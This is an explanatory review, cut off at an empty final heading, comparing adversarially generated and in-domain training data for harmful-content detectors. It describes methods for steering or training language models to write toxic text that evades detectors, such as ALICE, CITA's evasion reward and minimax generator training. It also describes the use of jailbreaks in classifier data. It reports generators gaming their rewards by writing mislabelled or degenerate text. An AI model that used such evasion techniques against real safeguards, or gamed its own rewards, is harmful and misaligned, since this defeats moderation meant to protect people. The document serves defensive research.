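# Training harmful-content detectors on generated adversarial data versus in-domain data

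## The choice of training data for a harmful-content detector

A harmful-content detector is a program that labels text as harmful or not harmful. It is also called a classifier, moderation model or guard model. Social media platforms use detectors to find abuse in users' posts, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen questions and answers. Detection is a form of text classification, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define as assigning predefined labels to a text. Their survey of 372 studies, *Guardians and Offenders*, sorts harm into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, and a single message can belong to several of these groups.

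Developers can train a harmful-content detector on labelled posts from the platform where it will be used. They can also have a language model write new texts and select those that existing detectors misclassify. Generated text costs less than human annotation and can supply kinds of abuse that are rare in collected posts, but its effect on a detector's performance on real posts varies between benchmarks.

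### From language model to detector

Most detectors begin as a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, continuing its training on labelled examples of the new task. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer model from Google, in a common way. BERT turns a text into lists of 768 numbers, one list for each word or word fragment and one for a marker at the start. The researchers added a single layer that uses the marker's list to classify the text as offensive or safe. During training, an algorithm compares each classification with the human label and adjusts the weights of the whole network to reduce the error.

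This takes little training. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) made only three training passes over their examples in *Self-Train, Then Buy*. The finished detector outputs a probability that a text is harmful, and its operator picks the threshold above which it flags the text. Some newer guard models start from much larger chatbot models and give their verdict in words. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such family, which the Qwen team fine-tuned on more than 1.19 million samples, some from human annotators and some synthetic.

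A detector learns what counts as harmful only from labeled examples, so it learns whatever separates the two labels, which can be a topic or a single word. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a social-media dataset in which over 93% of mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic posts. A detector trained on such data can lower its error by treating the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. It will then flag harmless sentences about minorities and miss hostile ones that contain no slur or swearword.

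Ordinary testing often misses gaps in a detector's training data, because the test texts usually come from the same collection and have the same gaps. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with 3,728 short test cases written to cover 29 specific abilities. One set contains harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, for example by saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Two BERT detectors labelled only 12.8% and 12.0% of these correctly.

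Changing the dataset hurts performance similarly. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on each of three English hate-speech datasets and tested it on the other two. The average AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, was 0.672, where guessing gives 0.5. It rose to 0.891 after they fine-tuned the same detectors on 2,000 human-labelled examples from the target dataset.

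### Three sources of training data

Those 2,000 examples are in-domain data, meaning they come from the same dataset or platform as the test texts and are labelled under the same rules. They therefore match the test texts in topic and slang. But each new platform requires paying for new labelled examples, and the sample will contain few examples of abuse that is rare on the platform.

A public mixture pools several existing human-written datasets. For example, *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets in four languages and converts their labels to Hate and Neutral. Pooling adds variety at almost no cost because the data is already labelled, but the datasets were labelled under different rules.

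Generated adversarial data consists of harmful and harmless texts that a language model writes so that detectors will misclassify them. Each text is called a red-team sample, after the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults. The harmless texts matter because a detector can also fail by flagging too much.

Much generated text is not adversarial in this sense. ToxiGen, a dataset that Hartvigsen and colleagues built with the language model GPT-3, contains both kinds. GPT-3 produced 260,012 of its statements by continuing lists of example sentences about 13 minority groups. These were meant to provide roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements for every group, including groups that earlier datasets had neglected. For another 14,174 statements, the researchers used a detector to steer GPT-3 towards wording that the detector would misjudge. If a detector improves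 after training on all of ToxiGen, the reason may be that the dataset covers groups missing from the detector's first training set, so the improvement would not be evidence that adversarial generation works.

### Labelling policy

Suppose someone posts a swearword about having forgotten their keys, without attacking anyone. The post would be non-hateful in HateCheck, because Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members. It would be offensive in OLID, a Twitter dataset presented in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019), because the annotation scheme classes all profanity as offensive, whether or not it has a target. Each label is correct under its dataset's labelling policy, the rules annotators use to decide what counts as harmful.

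Hate and offence are different things, and the two datasets were never presented as measuring the same one, but public mixtures erase the difference. Three of the sixteen datasets in the mixture above had separate classes for hate and offence, and the researchers merged both into Hate. They warn that this simplification may inflate apparent recall on some of the datasets. Shubeli and colleagues had a similar difficulty because, in their version of one dataset, 69.8% of the "hate" examples are tweets that most annotators had called merely offensive.

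Better annotation would not remove the disagreement over what counts as hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) traces it to legal, institutional and scholarly definitions that differ in scope, and *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of how hate-speech datasets are created, treats their diversity as natural and unavoidable. The benchmarks in *PersonaHate* (2026), a study of synthetic training data, include one that labels content as hate, offensive or normal and another that grades severity. According to *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), differing annotation guidelines can hurt a model's performance on datasets it wasn't trained on.

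The Qwen team's figures indicate the size of the effect. Their detector has a third label, "controversial", for borderline texts, which count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On a benchmark called Aegis, the largest version scored an F1 (defined below) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Changing only the treatment of borderline texts, with the same network and the same texts, therefore moved the score by 12 to 15 points. This suggests that in-domain training data have an advantage that has little to do with understanding language, because they contain the local annotators' decisions on borderline texts.

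Some recent detectors take a written policy as part of their input, which should in principle remove their dependence on the training data. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares one of these, Shieldstral, with detectors such as Llama Guard 4, which was fine-tuned on a fixed list of harms. The evidence so far is mixed. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted from the policy only the rule a text had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B switched its verdict in 64% of cases, while DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, switched in 36%. It seems that fine-tuning can make a model follow the policy it learned in training over the one it is given.

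### Measuring a detector

*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares training data for Chinese toxicity detectors using test sets of 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless texts each. The table compares two hypothetical detectors on such a set: one that flags 850 of the toxic texts and 100 of the harmless ones, and a useless one that labels every text toxic.

| Measure | Definition | Imagined detector | Always "toxic" |
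|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels as a share of all texts | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Precision | truly toxic texts as a share of flagged texts | 89.5% | 66.7% |
| Recall | flagged texts as a share of toxic texts | 85.0% | 100% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 87.2% | 80.0% |
| False-positive rate | flagged texts as a share of harmless texts | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack success rate | toxic texts with the label "safe", as a share of toxic texts | 15.0% | 0% |

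The useless detector gets 66.7% accuracy and an F1 of 80%, so a meaningful score on this test must be well above 50%. The table gives F1 for the toxic class. Macro F1, the plain average over both classes, is only 40% for the useless detector because it never identifies a harmless text. Weighted F1 counts each class by its frequency and can make a detector look much better than it is. On Wikipedia comments, about 90% of them safe, Dinan and colleagues measured a weighted F1 of 94.8% for a simple word-averaging classifier whose F1 on offensive comments was 71.4%.

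Precision depends on how common toxic texts are. If the imagined detector screened nine harmless texts for every toxic one, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall from 89.5% to about 32%, and about two of every three flags would be false alarms. Readers cannot see this from results on a mostly toxic test set unless the researchers report false positives separately.

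AUC does not require choosing a threshold. On this test set, it is the share of all 500,000 pairs of one toxic and one harmless text in which the toxic text has the higher score. Shubeli and colleagues chose it because it stays comparable between datasets with different shares of hate. However, AUC does not measure how the detector performs at a particular threshold, which is what matters to a platform using it.

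Attack success rate is the usual measure for red-team samples. It equals one minus recall if every sample counted is harmful. Generators often produce harmless text, which a detector is right to pass, so Kang and colleagues count only samples that a judge separate from the detector has confirmed as toxic. If a generator writes 1,000 texts, 700 of them toxic, and the detector passes 300 toxic texts and all 300 harmless ones, the attack success rate is 300 out of 700, or 43%. Without the judge, it would appear to be 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. A detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the false-positive rate is needed to interpret the result.

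### People, then language models, as adversaries

Researchers trained detectors on their own failures before they used language models to find those failures. Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that their BERT detector would label safe, then retrained it on the results, repeating the process for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. For comparison, they collected another 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who were not trying to fool a detector. Training on adversarial messages made the detector more robust to new attacks but worse on the original dataset of Wikipedia comments. On test messages from the adversarial rounds, the detector trained on adversarial messages reached an F1 of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary messages. On the Wikipedia comments, the adversarially trained detector scored 78.0, the one trained on ordinary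 messages 82.1, and the one trained on Wikipedia alone 83.3.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did the same on a larger scale. They started with a detector trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets and asked trained annotators to write texts that would fool it. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, many of them in pairs where a small edit turns a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse. The share of entries that fooled the current detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last, even as the annotators grew more skilled. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but the test was not fully independent because the annotators had received a list of known weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests. The study also had no control group of equally many ordinary texts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the adversarial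 method and how much from adding 41,000 carefully labelled examples.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write questions for a chatbot and a detector of offensive language to judge the replies. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke such replies, one version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Greater difficulty came at the expense of diversity, and a training set for a detector needs both. ToxiGen, from the same year, targeted the detector itself.

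A language model can write far more text than 20 annotators can, but the text can be repetitive, fail to match its intended label or differ from what people post. Does training on this text improve detection across benchmarks, including on texts from other sources? Does it help a team that already has real labelled posts? Where does a detector trained on in-domain data still perform better?

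## Generating the adversarial samples

Most of ToxiGen came from prompting alone. Hartvigsen and colleagues built two lists of example sentences for each group, one toxic and one harmless. They started with sentences from news articles, blogs and forums, showed some of them to GPT-3, and added its best continuations to the lists. They then prompted GPT-3 with examples from each list and gave the sentences it produced that list's label. This method gives researchers control over topic and label, but nothing in it makes the sentences hard for a detector to classify.

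Adversarial generation also needs a signal that favours text a detector misclassifies. Several methods get this signal from a detector's classifications. Others use written rules or deliberately vary the output, on the assumption that some of it will be hard to classify. The signal determines what the generator produces, including its mistakes, and therefore what a detector can learn from the generated text.

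### Steering each word with a detector

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. ALICE, the method behind ToxiGen's 14,174 adversarial statements, interferes at this point and leaves the model itself unchanged. It scores each candidate token with a weighted sum of two log-probabilities:

score = λ_L · log p(token, given the text so far) + λ_C · log p(desired class, given the text so far plus the token)

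ALICE scores each candidate token by combining two probabilities, one from GPT-3 and one from a detector. Hartvigsen and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so the ranking depends on the product of the two. Suppose GPT-3 gives one token a probability of 0.20 and another 0.05, and the detector gives the resulting texts probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 of being harmless. The products are 0.02 and 0.03, so ALICE ranks the second token higher, although GPT-3 alone would pick the first token four times as often as the second. The GPT-3 term keeps the sentence fluent. ALICE uses these scores in a beam search that keeps the ten best partial sentences at every step.

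The researchers used ALICE in two directions against a detector based on HateBERT, a BERT model with extra training on abusive text. To produce false negatives, they gave GPT-3 toxic examples and steered it towards text that the detector would call harmless. To produce false positives, they gave it harmless examples and steered it towards text that the detector would call toxic. The false positives are useful as hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. A detector trained on both kinds can no longer reduce its error by treating the mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. ALICE did little to remove slurs and swearwords because prompting alone had already avoided most of them. Of the statements generated by prompting alone, 98.1% contain none, compared with 99.7% of those generated with ALICE.

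When ALICE steers the continuation of a toxic list towards text that the detector rates as harmless, the text sometimes really is harmless. Hartvigsen and colleagues mention this as a benefit, since it offers a way to detoxify a language model's output, but in a training set it produces mislabelled examples, because the sentence keeps the label "toxic" from its list. ALICE also has to run a new search for every sentence and apply the detector to candidate continuations at each step. This extra computation may be one reason why ALICE supplied only 5% of ToxiGen.

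### Rewarding evasion and quality

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The model generates several outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes outputs like the higher-reward ones more probable. Kang and colleagues used this method in the second of three stages of CITA, their pipeline for generating toxic comments in Chinese.

The first stage trained the generator to write toxic posts. Kang and colleagues took toxic posts from five public Chinese datasets and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a short context in which someone might have posted each one. After filtering, they had 13,603 pairs of context and post. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,242 pairs and kept the contexts from the other 1,361 for evaluation. Of the generator's replies to those contexts, 725 (53%) were truly toxic. The same five datasets later served as benchmarks for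 the trained detector, so the generator's output is not independent of the benchmarks.

In the second stage the generator wrote eight replies to each context, and each reply y received the reward

r(y) = λ_eva · r_eva(y) + λ_qual · r_qual(y)

The evasion term r_eva is +1 if a detector labels the reply safe and −1 if it labels it toxic. For the quality term r_qual, a judge scores the reply from 1 to 5 for harmful intent, indirectness, naturalness and the absence of obviously toxic wording. Kang and colleagues rescale this score linearly to run from 0 to 1. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the mean reward of the eight replies from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Replies with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less probable, while a penalty keeps the generator close to its first-stage version.

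To measure what each term contributes, Kang and colleagues repeated the training with one of them removed. Human annotators checked how many outputs were truly toxic. The last column gives the average attack success rate against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B, counting only toxic outputs.

| Reward during training | Truly toxic outputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 53% | 47.9% |
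| Evasion only | 9.60% | not measured |
| Quality only | 52.75% | 53.11% |
| Evasion and quality | 77.51% | 59.07% |

Training the generator with evasion as the only reward failed. The evasion term is +1 when the detector labels a text safe and −1 otherwise, and the easiest way to earn +1 is to write something safe. Suppose six of the eight replies are toxic and the detector catches them all, while the other two are harmless but irrelevant to the context. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so after normalization the irrelevant replies score +1.73 and the toxic ones −0.58. Training therefore makes irrelevant replies more common in the next batch. A generator that wrote only harmless or meaningless text would earn close to the maximum, while one that wrote only toxic text and got 40% of it past the detector would average −0.2. Kang and colleagues describe the actual outputs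 as abnormal, irrelevant or weak in meaning, and too few were toxic to measure an attack success rate.

Adding the quality term changes which reply scores highest. If both terms have equal weight, a harmless remark scores 1, a subtle toxic reply that the detector catches scores at most 0, and one that it misses scores up to 2. Harmless text still scores higher than toxic text that the detector catches, so the generator has to produce some toxic replies that the detector misses early on. It had a good chance of doing so because more than half of its output was toxic from the start.

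Training on quality alone did not change the share of toxic outputs, which is puzzling because the judge gives harmless replies its lowest score. Kang and colleagues do not explain this, and they report a single figure for each reward, so the rise to 77.51% might be smaller or larger in another run. That uncertainty matters little for the fall to 9.60%, which is large and has a clear cause. Even without the evasion term, the quality term made the samples harder to detect, raising the attack success rate from 47.9% to 53.11%. This is probably because the judge rewards indirectness, which is difficult for detectors anyway.

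During training, GPT-4o-mini served as both the detector, which read only the reply, and the judge, which also read the context. To earn the full reward, a reply had to look safe to the detector and harmful to the judge. Some of these replies may be harmful only in context, and a detector that reads one comment at a time could not recognise those.

In the third stage, four small models each rewrote the text in a different way while keeping its meaning. Three annotators rated the rewritten comments as more evasive but less natural, with naturalness falling from 4.20 to 3.59 on a five-point scale. The average attack success rate across seven detectors rose from 59.5% to 68.4% in the second stage, but only to 69.5% in the third. So most of the difficulty in CITA's samples comes from hostility that the reader has to infer, which is also the main thing a detector can learn from them.

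### Training generator and detector in turn

CITA's reward uses a fixed detector. But once developers retrain a detector on the samples, it stops making many of its old errors, and the generator has to find new ones. Two studies of guard models for chatbots therefore alternate between training the generator and training the detector. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and a second tries to classify them.

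Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, started from about two million labelled texts in English, French, Spanish and German. Their detector has 0.5 billion parameters and their generator 8 billion. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes eight new texts from each labelled text, in a chosen language, with instructions that should preserve the original label.
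2. The detector labels the new texts.
3. The researchers add the texts it got wrong to the training set and retrain the detector from scratch.
4. They train the generator on pairs of texts from the same original, one that the detector got wrong and one that it got right, so that texts of the first kind become more probable.

Deng and colleagues also analyse the procedure as a game in which the detector minimises, and the generator maximises, the quantity

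E[−log p(y | x)] − β · KL(generator, original generator)

Here x is a generated text, y is its label and p(y | x) is the probability the detector gives to that label. The first term is the detector's average loss, which grows as the detector becomes more confident in wrong answers. The second measures how far the generator has moved from its original version, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing alone. They also prove that alternating updates approach it at a steady rate if β is large enough.

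That condition limits how adversarial the generator can become. Against a fixed detector, the best generator multiplies the original probability of each text by p(y | x) to the power −1/β, where p(y | x) is the probability the detector gives to the right label. If two texts were equally probable at first, and this probability is 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other, the harder text becomes nine times as probable as the easier one when β = 1, but only 1.25 times as probable when β = 10. The proof also assumes that each side finds its exact best response in every round and that every generated text keeps its label. Two rounds of neural-network training do not meet these assumptions, so the guarantee does not extend to the detector that Deng and colleagues built.

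To protect the labels, the original generator rates each new text for harm from 1 to 5. A text that fools the detector counts as a success only if its rating fits the label. If the rating does not fit, the text can enter a training pair only as the example to avoid. This check serves the same purpose as the quality term in CITA's reward.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without such a check. The Apple team used a 300-million-parameter detector and a 7-billion-parameter generator. In their first, cautious approach, they ranked the training texts by the detector's loss, discarded the top 20% as probable errors, and fine-tuned the generator on the remaining texts with above-average loss. The generator then wrote 10,000 new examples for the detector. In their second approach, they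 trained the generator with GRPO, using the detector's loss as the only reward.

The generator soon learned to write safe text when instructed to write unsafe text, and vice versa, because mislabelled text tends to get a higher reward. A harmful text that the detector gives a 20% probability of being harmful gets a reward of 1.6, the negative logarithm of 0.2. A harmless text labelled "harmful", which the detector correctly gives a 1% probability, gets 4.6. A better detector makes the problem worse, because greater confidence in the right answer means a higher reward for the wrong label. The cautious approach had some protection against this, since it discarded the texts with the highest loss.

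Ilin and colleagues encountered a second failure, generator collapse, with PPO and REINFORCE, two reinforcement-learning algorithms that constrained the generator less than GRPO. When the rewards were too similar, the output quickly degenerated into repeated code comments or strings of punctuation and the word "and". They also found that a poorly trained detector leads the generator to produce trivial examples, which the detector then overfits, so they recommend training the detector for at least three passes over the data before adversarial training begins.

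They measured the effect on ToxicChat, a test set of real users' messages to a chatbot. Like AUC, AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) needs no threshold, but it is more sensitive to false alarms when harmful texts are rare.

| Training data for the detector | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets, after cleaning | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Plus samples from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 |
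| Plus samples after one round of GRPO | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| Plus samples after two rounds of GRPO | 47.0 | 69.4 |

Samples from the fine-tuned generator helped the detector rank texts by harmfulness, as the higher AUPR indicates, but they also shifted its scores so that it classified fewer texts correctly at the existing threshold. A new threshold might fix this. The second round of GRPO worsened the ranking too, which no threshold can fix. On three other test sets, samples from the fine-tuned generator raised F1 by 2.0 to 3.5 points, so they did not hurt the detector everywhere. Ilin and colleagues conclude that the gains from fine-tuning the generator level off after one iteration.

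Deng and colleagues likewise saw the largest improvement in the first round. Their detector's errors were mostly in the languages with little training data. English made up 81% of the original texts but 13% of the first-round samples, while German rose from 4.5% to 35%. Selecting errors thus directed the generator to the gaps in the data without anyone having to specify them. The improvement may therefore come from having more German, French and Spanish text, whether or not that text was adversarial. A comparison with a detector trained on equally many ordinary texts in those languages would show whether the adversarial samples helped more.

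### Generating from rules and for coverage

Researchers can also generate adversarial samples without using a detector's classifications. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to stop chatbots from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is prohibited.

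A language model without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each question. A second model removes refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating the remaining ones, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get around a chatbot's safeguards). They also have a model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and write new attacks, some of which span several turns of conversation. They add harmless questions from a separate pool to reduce false positives.

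The constitution is a labelling policy, as defined in the previous section, and the examples teach a detector what that policy permits and prohibits. If the policy changes, developers can edit the constitution and generate new data, whereas a team with in-domain data would have to relabel its posts. Developers use the permitted categories to generate harmless texts on the same subjects as the harmful ones, which Sharma and colleagues consider essential for limiting needless refusals. In automated tests, a chatbot with such detectors refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data, compared with 14% without the detectors.

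The method has no direct way to discover errors that the people who wrote the list did not foresee. Sharma and colleagues relied on people for this, inviting 405 participants to attack a prototype. Their evidence also concerns a narrow field in which experts can write down what is prohibited. Rules for hate speech would have to settle the borderline cases on which existing datasets disagree.

*PersonaHate* aims for variety. Its texts are not strictly adversarial, because no detector was used to select them for difficulty. To imitate many different speakers, the researchers used GPT-4o to infer short descriptions of the likely writers of hateful posts on 4chan's politics board. They left the posts themselves out of the training data. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 257,000 of these personas and added 200,000 general ones from an existing collection. An algorithm then repeatedly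 picked the persona least similar to those already picked, until it had 2,285.

Eight language models wrote short monologues in the voice of each persona, expressing positive and negative views of each of 34 identity groups. This took 1.24 million prompts, about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time. Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.3% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.2%. The share of hateful texts ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Llama. A vote of six automated judges classified 13.9% of the 791,283 usable texts as hateful. The researchers then drew a balanced training set of 67,452 texts from the usable ones.

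Using more generators and more groups usually means more data, so an improvement could come from quantity alone. To control for this, the researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a 184-million-parameter successor to BERT, on sets of fixed size. The table shows F1 averaged over four benchmarks and five training runs.

| Training samples | Identity groups | Generators | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
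| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4 |

Greater diversity improves results at both dataset sizes. The 2,000 most varied samples do as well as 10,000 samples from one generator about five groups. Going from one generator to eight adds 6.3 points in the smaller set and 4.0 in the larger, while covering all 34 groups adds 1.8 and 2.3. The smaller gain from covering more groups is a little surprising, because the project set out to fill gaps in group coverage. Much of the improvement comes from one benchmark of Twitter posts, where F1 rises from 48.5 to 66.9 in the smaller set. On another benchmark, HateXplain, adding groups lowers F1 by 1.8 points.

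The size of these effects is less certain than the table suggests. For the same comparisons, the text of *PersonaHate* gives averages of 67.6, 68.9 and 69.3 with 2,000 samples and 69.1, 75.8 and 76.1 with 10,000. The conditions rank in the same order, but the benefit of diversity is much smaller than in the table with 2,000 samples and larger with 10,000, and the advantage of generators over groups nearly disappears. The paper also reports a significant gain of 10.2 points from group coverage, but this matches the difference between 64.5 with 2,000 samples and 74.7 with 10,000, so it appears to include the effect of five times as much data. The experiment has no set of 10,000 samples with all eight generators and all 34 groups, so it doesn't show whether the benefits of the two kinds of diversity add up at that size.

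The adversarial methods could also benefit from several generators. Kang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues each trained a single main generator against a detector. Rewarding a generator for fooling one detector tends to narrow its output further, much as the reward did in Perez and colleagues' experiment. Training several different generators against the detector would be an obvious way to keep the samples varied, but it would multiply the resources needed for the most resource-intensive step.

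## Filtering, labelling and adding harmless examples

### Intended and actual labels

Every red-team sample has an intended label, which comes from the generator's instructions or from the examples it was continuing. The label is right only if the generator wrote what was intended. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this on 62 toxic and 63 harmless prompts. From each prompt they generated one sentence by ordinary prompting and another with ALICE, and annotators rated the sentences for harm from 1 to 5, with scores above 3 counted as toxic. Toxic prompts produced toxic sentences 67.7% of the time with ordinary prompting and 40.3% of the time with ALICE. Harmless prompts were more reliable, producing harmless sentences 95.2% and 92.1% of the time.

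At these rates, 3,230 of every 10,000 ordinary sentences labelled "toxic" would be mislabelled, compared with 5,970 for ALICE.

A larger sample gave the opposite result. Annotators also rated 8,960 random sentences from the training data. Among those from toxic prompts, 66.9% of the ALICE sentences were toxic, compared with 57.9% of the ordinary ones. That would mean 3,314 wrong labels per 10,000 with ALICE and 4,209 without it. The small test used the same prompts for both methods and the large one did not, so differences between the prompts might explain the reversal, and it is unclear whether ALICE makes the labels worse. In both samples, about a third or more of the "toxic" labels were wrong with either method.

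Hartvigsen and colleagues still trained their detectors on the prompt labels. Suppose a training set has 10,000 ordinary sentences from toxic prompts and 10,000 from harmless ones, with the error rates of the larger sample. Leaving aside ambiguous cases, about 6,800 of the sentences are actually toxic, and 85% of these are labelled "toxic". So are 32% of the 13,200 harmless sentences. A detector can learn from such data because the labels are still informative. But the errors are not spread evenly. Most of the mislabelled harmless sentences continue a list of toxic ones, so they probably resemble toxic text in topic and tone. They would be good hard negatives if they were labelled correctly, but as labelled they train the detector to flag sentences it should pass.

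The researchers later trained another detector on the 8,960 human-labelled sentences and released its predictions for the whole dataset as alternative labels. These labels probably correct many obvious errors, but on difficult sentences they replace the generator's mistakes with the detector's.

### Refusals, duplicates and overlap with test sets

Removing unusable text before labelling avoids paying people to judge it. The most common unusable texts are refusals. If a refusal keeps the toxic label intended for the requested text, it trains the detector to classify polite apologies as toxic. *ToxiLab* (2024) compared open models that are now old. At most 10% of the hate-speech samples from Llama 2 were valid, compared with at least 85% for Mistral and Vicuna, and Gemma refused altogether.

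*PersonaHate* describes a keyword filter for explicit refusals and a second filter for less obvious ones, such as disclaimers, comments about being a language model and general remarks about hate speech. The second filter caught another 8.6% of outputs, ranging from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude. The researchers also removed character names, stage directions, reasoning and fragments of fewer than ten characters. They give the same total of 791,283 texts before and after this cleaning, so it is unclear when the extra refusals were removed.

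Keyword filters work only in the languages they were written for. *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model that screens requests to chatbots in 46 languages. Its developers, at Astroware AI, found that an English filter had let through a Swahili refusal as a harmless example. They now convert each text to an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compare it with the embeddings of 16 typical refusals. Refusals had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine texts scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them well. Another filter removes repetitive text, which made up over 27% of one model's output in Yoruba.

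Duplicates give a few phrases too much weight in training. They are common because prompted models tend to write formulaic text, as *ToxiLab* found, and fine-tuning the generator can add more. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents but not hate speech, uses MinHash to find near-duplicates by comparing compact fingerprints of the texts. It searches the harmful and harmless texts separately, because a search across both would delete one text from many pairs that have similar wording but opposite labels, and those pairs are especially useful for training.

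Overlap between training and test data inflates the results. For ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues chose 792 test statements whose embeddings had a similarity of at most 0.7 to every training statement. HaloGuard needs a different safeguard because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart can be worded quite differently. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector may classify the test request by its familiar topic instead of its intent. The developers therefore group each request with its counterpart, rewritten versions and translations, and assign the whole group to one set.

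The main text of *PersonaHate* does not describe checking the generated texts for similarity to its four benchmarks. *PersonaHate* also used one of these benchmarks, HateXplain, to decide how many judges had to agree before a generated text counted as hateful, so test data influenced the training labels. There were only four settings to choose from, though, so any advantage on HateXplain is probably small.

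### Judging harmfulness

People can check every sample in a small dataset. Kang and colleagues did this after each stage of CITA, and rewrote only the 1,055 second-stage replies they had confirmed as toxic.

PersonaHate's corpus was too large for this, so all six judges were models. Four were general language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B) and two were moderation tools (OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 3). The general models read a short definition of hate speech and answered yes or no. The researchers chose the number of votes needed by running all six on 14,385 human-labelled posts from HateXplain. The table's last column is calculated from the other published figures.

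| Votes needed for "hate" | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normal posts labelled "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 67.8% | 95.9% | 79.4% | 35% |
| 4 of 6 | 74.2% | 91.8% | 82.1% | 24% |
| 5 of 6 | 81.8% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 13% |
| 6 of 6 | 85.2% | 30.7% | 45.1% | 4% |

They chose four votes, which gave the highest F1, but this was barely higher than the 81.8% that Gemini and Claude each reached alone. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, and these judges may share some. All four general models also wrote part of the dataset. A model that produces a certain kind of hostile text without refusing may also fail to recognise it as hateful.

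The precision of 74.2% is not a good estimate for the generated texts. The judges had an easier task on HateXplain because the researchers had removed its "offensive" posts, which lie between hateful and normal. But the judges must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless texts in the generated corpus. If they had flagged 24% of them, as they did on HateXplain, they would have labelled at least 24% of the corpus hateful, however little hate it contained, but they labelled only 13.9%.

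A direct check against human annotators is more informative. Three people labelled each of 400 generated texts, chosen to include both clear and disputed cases. The six judge models' vote matched the human majority on 87.0% of them. It matched on 276 (98.2%) of the 281 texts where all three people agreed. By subtraction, it matched on only 72 (61%) of the other 119, which is not much better than chance, so the vote is reliable only where people agree.

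The human annotators did not agree much with each other either. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average between two annotators was 0.411, compared with 0.727 between the judges and the human majority. A majority of three is steadier than any one of its members and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher figure does not show that the judges are better than people. The 0.411 may also overstate the disagreement. All three annotators agreed on 281 of 400 texts, which implies that two annotators agreed about 80% of the time. That would normally give a kappa nearer 0.6 for this mix of labels.

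ToxiGen's annotators chose among three categories and were unanimous on 55.2% of the test statements. Even a clear human verdict can be wrong, as when the annotators rated a friendly message to an online movement as harmless, probably because they did not know the movement is misogynist.

### The cost of strict filtering

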